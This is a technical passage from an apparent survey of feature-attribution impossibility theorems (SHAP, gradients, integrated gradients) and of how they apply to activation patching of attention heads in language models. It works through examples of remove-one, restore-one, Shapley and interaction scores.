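These results are good evidence that the problem occurs in networks trained in the usual way, because nobody designed these networks to mislead a test. The tests concern small changes near the input, whereas SHAP compares the output with outputs elsewhere in the baseline distribution. The tests are still reasonable, because people often interpret SHAP scores as describing small changes, but the results do not justify rejecting SHAP for measuring a difference from the baseline.

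The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. In the one-feature example, the gradient distinguishes the first two models, with slopes of 1 and −1. But it describes only the effect of an extremely small change in the input. For example, f(x) = −x + 0.001 sin(2000x) has a slope of 1 at x = 0, but at x = 0.1 its output is about −0.101. The small sine term reverses the slope at x = 0 but barely affects the function's overall downward trend.

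### Asking the model directly

A user with access to the model can change a feature and observe the output. For example, the user needs only two evaluations to learn whether increasing an applicant's income by $5,000 lowers the predicted risk. Checking that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range requires more evaluations, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many.

Their test evaluates the model at n random values of the feature, keeps the other features fixed, and rejects the null hypothesis if any output differs from the original. A constant model never produces a difference, so the specificity is 1. Suppose the model is L-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the feature by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. For a range of width δ and a change in output of at least ε, the sensitivity is

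1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The reason is that the output cannot return to its original value immediately. If it differs by ε at some point, it also differs everywhere within a distance of ε/L on either side. A random value falls in this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and the test misses the change only if all n values fall outside it. If the largest difference is at the end of the range, the stretch extends in only one direction, so the probability halves to ε/(Lδ) and the test needs about twice as many evaluations.

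Bilodeau and colleagues give an example in which about 20,000 evaluations at random values achieve a sensitivity of roughly 90%. Evenly spaced values would require fewer evaluations. If the range is divided into more than Lδ/(2ε) equal intervals, evaluating the middle of each is certain to detect the change, even at the end of the range. Random values need about 2.3 times as many evaluations for a 90% chance of detecting it, so a little under 10,000 evenly spaced values should be enough in the example.

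Evaluating a small model 20,000 times takes little compute, and estimating Shapley values can require a similar number of evaluations. For example, sampling 1,000 orders of 16 features takes about 15,000 evaluations of v. But the Shapley estimate scores all 16 features, whereas the direct test covers one feature of one input. Varying two features together, with 10,000 values for each, would take 100 million evaluations. Direct querying is therefore best for a specific question about a few features, and less suitable for a general search for important ones.

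The formula also requires an upper bound on L. For a neural network, a bound that is certain to hold may be far above the actual rate of change, which greatly increases the number of evaluations needed. Only negative results depend on the bound, even after thousands of queries, because a single query that reveals a change shows that the feature matters whatever the value of L.

### A reply from additive models

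Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, object that the tests rest on a misunderstanding of what SHAP measures. On their account, a SHAP value is like the height of a curve, but the tests treat it as a slope. They give the example of f = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features uniform between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the first feature's score is cos(π/2) = 0, although the model depends on that feature. They recommend judging whether a feature matters by its scores across many inputs.

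They call the scores obtained by changing one feature at a time the SHAP trace and point out that it can be used to answer all of Bilodeau and colleagues' local questions. In the one-feature example, the score at any value x is f(x) + 1. Moving the feature from 0 to 0.1 changes the first model's score from 1 to 1.1 and the second's from 1 to 0.9, so the trace distinguishes the two models.

This reply is right about what the scores mean, but the theorem still applies to a single score. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that their result is compatible with the theorem, which concerns scores at one point. The trace also requires new calculations at each value of the feature. If the user only wants to know how the output changes, it is simpler to evaluate f at those values, because each SHAP value requires many evaluations of f.

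Practitioners often select features by averaging the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the data and discarding features with small averages, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes. In an additive model with independent features, an average of zero means that fⱼ equals its overall mean at practically every data point, so the feature has no effect on the predictions there. A SHAP value of zero at a single input does not justify this conclusion.

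Enouen and Liu also argue that SHAP's main limitation is its inability to represent interactions, and that these impossibility theorems do not reveal it. They suggest training an additive model on the same data and checking whether it matches the original model's accuracy. If it does, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset.

Several of their models failed the check. On hourly bicycle rentals, an additive model left 17.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. Allowing interactions among up to three features reduced the additive model's figure to 6.2%. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard image network identified 65.0% correctly, compared with 33.2% for an additive model based on separate image patches. They acknowledge that better training might narrow such gaps.

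This check is useful for detecting interactions, but even when a model passes, a single score can still be an unreliable guide to its local behaviour. All the models in the one-feature table would pass because they are additive. An additive model is easier to understand mainly because a user can plot the whole curve for each feature and see where it rises and falls.

### What a score rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study more broadly whether a user can learn anything from an explanation about the model's predictions at other points. They start with the class of functions the model might belong to. Knowing the prediction at x₀ lets the user rule out functions that make a different prediction there, and knowing the explanation lets the user also rule out those with a different explanation.

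They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other points. It is uninformative if, with probability 1 over the choice of sample, the functions consistent with the explanation can still produce every pattern that was possible without it. Such an explanation may still exclude individual functions, but it doesn't narrow down the model's predictions on the sample.

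SHAP is provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth when the data has a positive probability density. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, called leaves, and gives one output for each. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. If x₀ = (2, 1), for example, these points form a cross where x₁ = 2 or x₂ = 1. A random data point almost never lies on the cross, so a sufficiently deep tree can place each data point in a tiny leaf that avoids the cross and give it any prediction. If the tree's other outputs off the cross are adjusted to keep the average unchanged, the SHAP values at x₀ stay the same.

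The result also holds for additive models in which the function for each feature is an arbitrarily deep tree. This is surprising because SHAP gives each function's exact contribution at x₀. However, the functions can take almost any value away from x₀. As in Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples, the result does not depend on interactions. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP explanations for any finite number of inputs remain uninformative for these classes. The result does not apply to Enouen and Liu's trace because it gives a whole curve of scores.

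Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for gradients. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and even for functions whose steepness is limited, because the slope can still change over an arbitrarily short distance. They become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope changes.

SHAP becomes informative for trees whose depth is at most some number K, because such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves and cannot fit more than 2ᴷ points arbitrarily. But a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, so the proof may not rule anything out until the sample has about a thousand points. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

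Correlated features can make the scores less informative even for simple functions. In one example from Günther and colleagues, two features are always equal, so the data lie on a diagonal line. The usual (marginal) form of SHAP also evaluates the model away from that line. Changing the model's outputs there can change the scores without changing any prediction on real data. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes SHAP uninformative for functions that are constant within the squares of a grid and average zero over the data.

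### Does the worst case matter for trained models?

Trained networks are not arbitrary functions. A deep tree can isolate every data point in a tiny leaf, but training may be very unlikely to produce such a tree. An explanation could therefore make some predictions much more probable without ruling out the alternatives. Günther and colleagues count only what an explanation excludes with certainty and leave arguments based on high probability to future research, so their theorems alone cannot show that SHAP is useless for models people train.

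Bilodeau and colleagues largely answer this objection for the tasks they tested. If training usually produced models whose SHAP values indicated their local behaviour, their experimental results should have been well above the diagonal, but they were not. The experiments covered only tabular and image models, however, and a smoother model or a closer baseline could give better results.

In the one-feature example, smoothness would make the score more informative about the slope at the input. Suppose the score is 1 and the slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the feature. By Taylor's theorem, the slope at the input lies between −1 − β/2 and −1 + β/2. If β is less than 2, the output must fall as the feature starts to rise. If β is larger, the sign of the slope remains uncertain. More generally, for a score of s and a baseline at distance d above the input, the slope lies within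 βd/2 of −s/d. A closer baseline therefore narrows the range of possible slopes, but the score then describes the effect of a smaller change in the feature. Models with sharp bends, such as the piecewise linear one in the proof, have no such limit on how quickly their slope changes.

A user who sees only a score doesn't know β. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that a loan applicant cannot assume a bank would avoid an erratic decision function. They propose that whoever provides an explanation should also report how stable it is and which conclusions it supports. For SHAP, their proposed explanation card includes explanations for several inputs and information about whether the scores connect to the prediction.

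Their example of a loan decision uses a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would reverse the decision. A decision tree rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the recommended change is to save 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, saving more would also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but changing jobs might alter the result. A single attribution score leaves out such facts about nearby inputs.

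## Do the impossibility results hold for network components?

The theorem on random guessing concerns small changes to a continuous feature, such as a loan applicant's income. It does not apply directly to ordinary patching experiments, where a head either keeps its clean activation or gets the replacement. Interactions between components still cause a similar failure, but one more patching run is enough to answer the researcher's question.

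### Checking the assumptions

We can treat each component's mask (1 for clean, 0 for replaced) as an input feature. The value function v then serves as the model, the clean run as the input, and the fully corrupted run as the baseline. The natural question about one feature becomes a question about one component's remove-one effect.

| Assumption of the theorem | Two-state patching |
|---|---|
| The feature can take every value in a range around the input | Fails, because the only values are 0 and 1 |
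| The baseline has some probability outside the range the user asks about | Fails, because the only possible change moves the component to its baseline |
| The class of models is rich | Holds for networks in general, because some ReLU network fits any table v if each run sends a different vector to the later layers |
| The scores are complete | Holds for Shapley values and cumulative patching, but not for restore-one or remove-one effects |
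| The scores are linear | Holds for all of these methods |

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* notes that its proof would also work for discrete features with "more than a few distinct values". Two values are too few because the proof fixes how a model behaves near the input and then adjusts its output further away until the feature has the desired score. A component with two states has no other values at which to adjust the output. If v is additive, a complete and linear score has to equal the difference in v between the component's two states, which is its remove-one effect. The published proof uses additive models as counterexamples, but for two-state components they are the one case in which the scores answer the question exactly.

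The missing assumptions hold if researchers scale an activation gradually instead of switching it between its clean and corrupted values. Let a strength of 1 be the clean activation and 0 the corrupted one, and allow values slightly beyond both. A researcher can then ask whether weakening a head by 10% would lower the output, and the theorem applies to Shapley values and integrated gradients as it does for income. For example, suppose the overlapping heads send signals of 3 and 2 to a later component that caps their sum at 3. Weakening head A's signal of 3 by 10% reduces the sum from 5 to 4.7, so the output stays at 3. Head A has a Shapley value of 2, but it can lose two thirds of its signal before the output starts to fall.

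### An on/off version

The following is a short calculation and not a published theorem. Suppose a researcher knows only the Shapley values s₁ and s₂ of two components, and wants to know the remove-one effect of the first. For any number t, set v(none) to zero and choose

first single effect = 2s₁ − t,

second single effect = s₂ − (t − s₁),

interaction = 2(t − s₁).

Adding half the interaction, t − s₁, to each single effect gives Shapley values of s₁ and s₂. Adding the whole interaction to the first component's single effect gives its remove-one effect, t. These two Shapley values are therefore compatible with any remove-one effect for the first component. The table shows four cases in which heads A and B have Shapley values of 2 and 1.

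| v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Interaction | Removing A | Removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Lowers the output by 2 | Lowers it by 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | Lowers the output by 1 | Has no effect |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | −4 | Has no effect | Raises it by 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | −6 | Raises the output by 1 | Raises it by 2 |

The top two rows are the additive and overlapping pairs. The total effect is 3 in every row, so knowing it would not help to tell the rows apart. By the argument behind the published theorem, a test that uses only the scores therefore cannot beat random guessing at determining whether removing A lowers or raises the output. This holds for any class of networks that includes both kinds of table.

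However, the cause is different. The published counterexamples need no interactions, but here an interaction of zero would force t to equal s₁. The four rows have different tables, so v contains the information that the researcher loses by reducing v to two scores.

A single run with A corrupted and B clean measures v(B), which gives the remove-one effect, 3 − v(B). Together with the two scores, that run also determines v(A), so the researcher has the whole table. Someone who wants to know what happens when a head is missing should therefore remove it. Calculating its Shapley value usually takes more compute and doesn't measure that effect.

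The same failure occurs when the interaction is shared unequally. Any fixed rule that gives A less than the whole interaction fails for some choice of interaction. If A receives all of it, A's score is its remove-one effect, but B's score is its restore-one effect, so B has the problem instead.

With two components, the scores preserve the difference between the remove-one effects, which is 1 point in every row. With three, they need not preserve even this difference. Let rᵢ be the desired remove-one effect of component i minus its Shapley value sᵢ. We set each single effect to sᵢ − rᵢ, the interaction between components 1 and 2 to r₁ + r₂ − r₃, and the interactions for the other two pairs in the same way. The Shapley values stay the same, and the remove-one effects are the ones we chose.

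For example, three heads can have Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1 but remove-one effects of 1, 2 and 3. The table that does this is

v(A) = 5, v(B) = 2, v(C) = −1, v(AB) = 3, v(AC) = 4, v(BC) = 5, v(ABC) = 6.

The head with the highest score is the one whose removal matters least. Pairwise interactions are enough to reverse the ranking completely.

### What the researcher may already know

The calculation describes what someone can infer from the scores if every table is possible. But a trained network is one fixed function with one table, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* says its theory doesn't rule out that training produces models whose scores are more reliable. Its experiments tested input features, so they don't show whether scores for heads are more reliable.

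The IOI measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the failure can happen in a trained model. If we treat a head and its bypass as two components, the head's Shapley value is the average of its restore-one and remove-one effects. This is (1.085 − 0.473)/2 = 0.31 for head 9.6 and (0.481 + 0.113)/2 = 0.30 for head 10.10. The scores are almost equal, but corrupting head 9.6 raises the logit difference by 0.47, while corrupting head 10.10 lowers it by 0.11. On subject–verb agreement, however, restore-one and remove-one effects rank the heads almost identically, so a score between them would give a similar ranking.

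A limit on the size of interactions makes the scores more useful. For two components, the effect of removing one differs from its Shapley value by half the interaction. If A has a Shapley value of 2 and the interaction is between -1 and 1, removing A lowers the output by 1.5 to 2.5. With the same Shapley value, removing A lowers the output for any interaction with a magnitude less than 4.

In a larger group with only pairwise interactions, the gap between a component's remove-one effect and its Shapley value is half the sum of its interactions, so small interactions can add up if the component has many of them. In the groups of 12 neurons that Yavuz studied, an interaction of just under 5% of the group's full effect would have gone undetected. If a neuron had interactions of that size and the same sign with all 11 partners, the gap would be about 27% of the full effect. If it interacted with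 only one partner, the gap would be at most 2.5%.

Assuming that components never hurt the output also narrows the range of t. For the heads with scores of 2 and 1, the formulas give v(A) = 4 − t and v(B) = 3 − t. If v never falls when a component becomes clean, both values must lie between 0 and 3, so t must lie between 1 and 3. This rules out the last two rows of the table. The assumption would be unsafe for the IOI circuit, where the Negative Name Mover Heads work against the correct answer.

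None of this knowledge can come from the scores. Measuring the interaction between two heads requires the same run that would answer the question directly, so a bound is mainly useful if the researcher can infer it from similar prompts or from a sample of other components.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant within each cell of a grid over the input space, provided every region of that space has positive probability. Components with two states give a similar grid, with 2ⁿ cells. This result is consistent with the calculation, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out any pattern of predictions. In the two-head example, scores of 2 and 1 rule out every table in which v(A) − v(B) is not 1, but the remove-one effect could still take any value. The proof also relies on a sample with a point in every cell, which requires at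 least four points for two heads and is infeasible for all the heads of GPT-2 small.

### Conflicts that need a continuous input

Two other impossibility results do not depend on interactions either, and both lose their force when each component has only two states.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, study models made of linear pieces. They prove that input scores for these models cannot in general be both complete and weakly dependent on the input. Weak dependence means that the scores depend on which piece the input lies in but not on where it lies within that piece. They define completeness broadly, requiring only that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. They explain that a linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant, so D scores are too few to represent them all.

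Their example shows how this affects integrated gradients. The model outputs x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1, and zero otherwise. With a baseline of zero, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 2.5 and 3.5 at the point (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking reverses even though the model outputs 3x₁ + x₂ at all three points and is therefore more sensitive to x₁ at each. The scores correctly account for the change from the baseline, but their ranking changes because part of the path from the baseline passes through the region where the model outputs x₁ + 3x₂.

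Weak dependence requires a region in which the input can vary. Ordinary patching uses only two isolated states, so the conflict does not arise. The constant is not a problem either, because researchers can report v(none) alongside the scores. Both problems return if researchers vary activations continuously.

Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by scoring biases (constants added inside neurons) as well as inputs. In a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of all inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient. These scores, called full-gradients, are complete and satisfy weak dependence, but they do not measure the effect of removal. For the overlapping heads with a cap, the output can be written as 3 − ReLU(3 − a − b), where a and b are the two signals. When both heads are clean, the ReLU outputs zero and small changes to either signal have no effect. Each head therefore scores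 0 and the constant outside the ReLU scores 3, even though corrupting A lowers the output by 1.

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study attribution scores used as advice to users. They call a method recourse sensitive if its scores point in a direction that would help the user enough whenever such a direction is within reach. A method is robust if a small change in the input never makes the scores jump. They prove that for some continuous models, no method can have both properties.

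A parabola shows why. Suppose the output is x², and a user who can move x by at most 2 wants to raise the output by at least 1. Moving right works from any x of at least −0.75, and moving left works from any x of at most 0.75. The score must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates neither direction even though both would work.

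This theorem assumes neither completeness nor linearity, so it also covers averaged gradients and counterfactual explanations. But it requires the possible inputs to include a line segment longer than the distance the user can move. Robustness imposes no restriction between two isolated states, because nothing can change gradually between them. The conflict could matter to researchers who steer a model by shifting its activations, because an activation vector can move continuously and two opposite shifts might both work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting the whole set of helpful directions in such cases, which is sensible because the difficulty comes from having to choose one.

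### A limit that does reach patching

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common explanation methods all fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's behaviour over some neighbourhood of inputs. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. KernelSHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, both use neighbourhoods of on/off inputs.

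Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns the distance between the network and the simple models, which is the worst-case error of the best simple model. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least this large. If the network is itself a simple model, the distance is zero and one explanation can be accurate everywhere.

We can calculate the distance for the overlapping heads. The table compares the four measured outputs with the predictions of different additive summaries. Predictions from restore-one effects start with the corrupted run's output and add the gains, while predictions from remove-one effects start with the clean run's output and subtract the losses.

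| | None clean | A clean | B clean | Both clean | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | |
| Restore-one effects | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Remove-one effects | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Best additive fit | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

An additive summary has an interaction of zero, but the measured interaction is −2. The errors in the four runs must make up the difference, so at least one error must be at least a quarter of that, or 0.5. The best fit is off by 0.5 in every run. Restore-one effects are exact for runs with at most one clean head, remove-one effects for runs with at most one corrupted head, and Shapley values for the fully clean and fully corrupted runs.

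The theorem alone is a weak reason to distrust a score, because the score may fail in a neighbourhood that nobody cares about. The theorem is a stronger reason to state which runs a score should predict, as Shah and colleagues did for their ablations.

It also affects how researchers compare methods. Han and colleagues explained a small neural network's predictions of life expectancy, then disturbed the features each method ranked least important. KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain and averaged gradients did best when it added random noise. A benchmark that corrupts components one at a time would similarly favour remove-one effects, even if other scores were better for another purpose.

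### Rankings across retrained models

The results so far concern a single model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ask whether a ranking of features can survive retraining. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. "Complete" here does not mean that scores sum to a total.

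If two features are correlated and different training runs can score them in opposite orders, no ranking can be complete, stable and correct for every model. This is because a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, a stable ranking must keep that order for every model, and the order is then wrong for any model that scores them the other way round. On a breast cancer dataset, two closely related measurements of size swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

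Caraker and colleagues also say the random-guessing theorem proves that completeness (the scores sum to the total) and linearity "cannot coexist". This is wrong, because SHAP has both properties and the theorem is about methods that have both. The mistake does not affect the retraining theorem, whose proof uses neither property.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, so retraining is not an issue for a researcher who studies one fixed network. But their argument applies to heads, even without correlation, if the researcher wants to generalise across training runs. Swapping the weights of two heads in the same layer swaps their scores but leaves the network's output unchanged on every prompt. If the scores differ, no ranking of head numbers can be faithful to both versions of the network.

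This follows trivially from arbitrary numbering, but it makes a remedy proposed for features harder to apply to heads. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging feature scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unstable. Income is the same feature in every model, whereas head 9.9 may copy names in one model and do something unrelated in the next. Averaging by head number would tend to give all the heads in a layer the same score, so researchers would first have to match heads across models by what they do.

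## What should be reported when components interact?

Restore-one effects, remove-one effects and Shapley values are all correct summaries of the same value function, but they measure different things. A researcher should therefore decide what to measure before choosing a score. Restore-one and remove-one effects require only two model runs for each component, while Shapley values average a component's effect over many combinations of clean and corrupted components.

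### Matching the score to the question

The table compares five scores for n components. The last column gives each score's value for the overlapping heads, where v(none) = 0, v(A) = 3, v(B) = 2 and v(A and B) = 3.

| Question | Score | Model runs | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the intact model need the component? | Remove-one effect | n + 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Is the component enough by itself? | Restore-one effect | n + 1 | 3 and 2 |
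| What does it add on average, if every number of clean partners is equally likely? | Shapley value | 2ⁿ, or m(n − 1) + 2 for m sampled orders | 2 and 1 |
| What does it add on average, if every set of clean partners is equally likely? | Banzhaf value | 2ⁿ, or a random sample | 2 and 1 |
| Which additive model best predicts random ablations? | Regression coefficient | At least n + 1, unless most coefficients are near zero | 1.2 and 0.2, if each head is clean 90% of the time |

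The remove-one effect of i is v(all) − v(all except i), and its restore-one effect is v(i) − v(none). The formulas for the two averages are:

Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Banzhaf value of i = Σ (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Both sums run over every set S that does not contain i. The regression fits a constant b and a coefficient wᵢ for each component by minimising the average of [v(S) − b − Σ wᵢ]² over the sampled runs, where Σ wᵢ is the sum of the coefficients of the components in S.

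If a researcher plans to switch off head B in a working model, the number to report is its remove-one effect of 0. Someone given its Shapley value of 1 would wrongly expect a loss. If the researcher plans to put B's clean activation into a corrupted run, the effect to report is 2.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average a component's marginal contribution over contexts, the sets of other components that are already clean. They can differ when there are more than two components. The Shapley value divides a Harsanyi dividend by the number of components in its set, |T|, while the Banzhaf value divides it by 2 to the power |T| − 1. Any one of the three backup heads is enough to raise the logit difference from 0 to 3, so each has a Shapley value of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 and a Banzhaf value of 3 − 3 + 0.75 = 0.75. The Banzhaf values sum to 2.25 rather than 3, so they are not complete.

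A report should also state the contexts over which a component's contribution was averaged. For a head in GPT-2 small, the Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other clean heads, from 0 to 143. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every set of other clean heads, and about 95% of these sets contain between 60 and 83 heads. It therefore describes what a head adds when roughly half of the model's heads are corrupted, which is far from ordinary use.

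The Banzhaf value is less sensitive than the Shapley value to where researchers draw a component's boundaries. In the AND pair, each head has a Banzhaf value of 1.5. If a researcher splits A into two halves that are both necessary, each half gets 0.75, so their total is still 1.5, whereas their Shapley values sum to 2. But B's Banzhaf value falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so the split changes how A compares with B.

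Regression finds the additive scores that best fit the runs a researcher wants to predict. Shah and colleagues call their version COAR (component attribution via regression). They used 50,000 random ablations for an image classifier with 2,306 components, 100,000 for one with 22,720 and 200,000 for one with 82,944.

The coefficients depend on how much of the network the researcher ablates. Suppose each head is clean with probability p, independently of the others. A head's coefficient is then its average output effect, meaning the average output when the head is clean minus the average output when it is corrupted. This is 3 − 2p for A and 2 − 2p for B. These coefficients approach the restore-one effects as p approaches 0 and the remove-one effects as p approaches 1. At p = 0.5 they are the Banzhaf values, and their average over p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. The same relations hold for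 any number of components, so all five scores average the same marginal contributions but weight the contexts differently.

### Showing what one number hides

Researchers can easily add the range of marginal contributions to any average they report. For the overlapping heads, A adds between 1 and 3 and B adds between 0 and 2. The range is more informative in the earlier three-head example, where A and B both have a Shapley value of 1.5. Head A adds 3 when C is corrupted and nothing when C is clean, while B adds 1 or 2. Reporting "1.5, from 0 to 3" for A and "1.5, from 1 to 2" for B distinguishes A, which C can replace, from B, which always helps.

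Liu and colleagues point out that fully describing the effects of one of k paths requires measuring it in 2ᵏ⁻¹ contexts, and the same count applies to components. The restore-one and remove-one effects are the two in this range that take the least compute to measure. Randomly sampling other contexts also shows how much the effect typically varies, although it can miss the extremes.

Measuring the gap between the total effect and the sum of the single effects takes even less compute. With restore-one effects, the gap equals the sum of all the joint dividends, which is −2 for the overlapping heads. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures the gap for a head and an MLP layer by ablating them separately and together, and divides its absolute value by the sum of the absolute values of the two single effects. For the overlapping heads, this ratio is 2/5 = 0.4 with restore-one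 effects but 2/1 = 2 with remove-one effects. Relative gaps are therefore comparable only between studies that patch in the same direction. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel in the gap, as they partly do in the IOI circuit.

Shapley residuals avoid this cancellation by giving each component its own measure of how much its effect depends on context. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024) cites the 2021 paper on these residuals by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues. The calculation of A's residual uses a cube whose corners are the entries of v and whose edges connect entries that differ in one component. Each edge where A becomes clean gets A's marginal contribution there, and every other edge gets zero. A least-squares fit then finds the value function u whose changes along the edges are closest to these numbers. The change in u from the fully corrupted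 corner to the fully clean one is A's Shapley value, and the mismatches on the edges are its residual.

For the overlapping heads, A's marginal contributions are 3 and 1. The closest u has values of 0 with neither head clean, 2.5 with A, 0.5 with B and 2 with both. It misses by 0.5 on each of the four edges, so the residual has length √(4 × 0.25) = 1. A's marginal contributions have length √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, so the residual is 32% of that. B's residual is also 1, but its marginal contributions of 2 and 0 have length 2, so its share is 50%. The residual is zero only if a component adds the same amount in every context. The exact calculation needs the whole table of v, so it suits small groups.

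With many components, it is more practical to test the additive model on held-out ablations. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using 240 combinations of the three Name Mover Heads, their eight backups and the two Negative Name Mover Heads. A model with one score per head explained 76% of the variation in held-out combinations. A model that used only the number of heads removed from each group explained 75%, and adding a single interaction between the Name Mover and Negative Name Mover groups raised this to 89%.

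Ablating whole groups of heads shows where the interaction comes from. Removing the Negative Name Mover Heads raised the logit difference by 2.27, and removing the Name Mover Heads lowered it by 0.30. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would have raised it by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14 because the negative heads have little left to suppress once the Name Mover Heads are gone.

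Large interactions do not always matter for prediction. On one prompt template, removing all the Name Mover Heads and all the backups lowered the logit difference by 1.87, more than twice the 0.81 expected from the separate losses. But adding this interaction to the group model raised the explained variation only from 75% to 77%. According to Erramilli, this is because a typical combination of ablations is far from removing both groups completely. A held-out error is therefore informative only if the researcher also reports which ablations they tested.

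In another experiment, Erramilli shifted the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An additive model explained 98.3% of the variation in Qwen's leaning towards refusal, and adding all 28 pairwise interactions brought no detectable improvement. In that case, it is reasonable to report one number per direction, as long as the 98.3% is reported with them.

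### Reporting interactions as separate terms

When the additive model predicts badly, a researcher can report interactions as well as a score for each component. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a family of reports that ranges from the Shapley value, which gives one score per component, to the full list of dividends, which gives one for every set of components. With the full list, no interaction has to be divided among components, but the list has 2ⁿ − 1 entries for n components. Stopping at pairs makes the list shorter, but the researcher must then decide how to handle interactions among three or more components.

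Several indices do this, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, collect their formulas. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction within a set T over contexts. In terms of dividends, it is

Σ d(S) / (|S| − |T| + 1), summing over every S that contains T.

The Shapley–Taylor index, when limited to pairs, leaves each component's own dividend alone and shares every larger dividend equally among the pairs inside it. The value for a pair is therefore

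Σ d(S) / [|S|(|S| − 1)/2], summing over every S that contains the pair.

Faith-Shap fits single and pair terms so that their sums are as close to v as possible. It matches the fully corrupted and fully clean runs exactly and gives the other runs the weights that would produce Shapley values if there were no pair terms. Faith-Banzhaf also finds the closest fit but weights every run equally.

In this example, three heads raise the output from 0 to 3 only if all three are clean. The only non-zero dividend is the trio's, which is 3. The table shows the terms each method gives when it includes no interactions larger than pairs, and the output those terms predict.

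| Method | Each head | Each pair | None clean | One clean | Two clean | All clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dividends without the trio | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, with a constant of 0.375 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.375 | 2.625 |

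No pair of heads has any effect here while the third is corrupted, yet all four indices give the pairs positive terms. Faith-Shap also gives each head a negative term, although no head ever lowers the output. These numbers come from fitting a three-way effect with pairs, so they should not be read as mechanisms. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap are both complete but give different values, and a rule that gave the trio's whole dividend to the pair AB would also be complete. Reporting pairs therefore still divides the effect by convention, but among pairs instead of single components. The Shapley interaction terms sum to 7.5 because the index measures the average strength of each interaction rather than dividing a total.

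The number of runs needed to measure every interaction grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. If only a few interactions matter, random ablations can find them with far fewer runs. Erramilli built an artificial system of 64 components in which only four of the 2,080 possible individual and pairwise effects were real. Testing every pair would take 2,016 runs, but 64 to 72 random combinations were enough to recover the four effects. With noisier measurements, the method could still identify the interacting pair even when its predictions were poor.

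ProxySPEX relies on a different regularity. Butler and colleagues found that when a group of components has a large interaction, its smaller subsets usually have large effects too. They therefore fit decision trees to the outputs of random ablations and extract the interactions from the trees. This took about a tenth as many runs as their previous method, but they acknowledge that it works less well when interactions don't follow this pattern.

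Interaction terms also depend on the choice of components, so the same program can be reported as having no interaction or a strong one. Erramilli compiled a small transformer to detect the letter A followed by B. An additive model was exact when one of the components was the finished detector. When the components recorded only the previous and current letters, an additive model explained about half of the variation, and adding the product of the two components made it exact.

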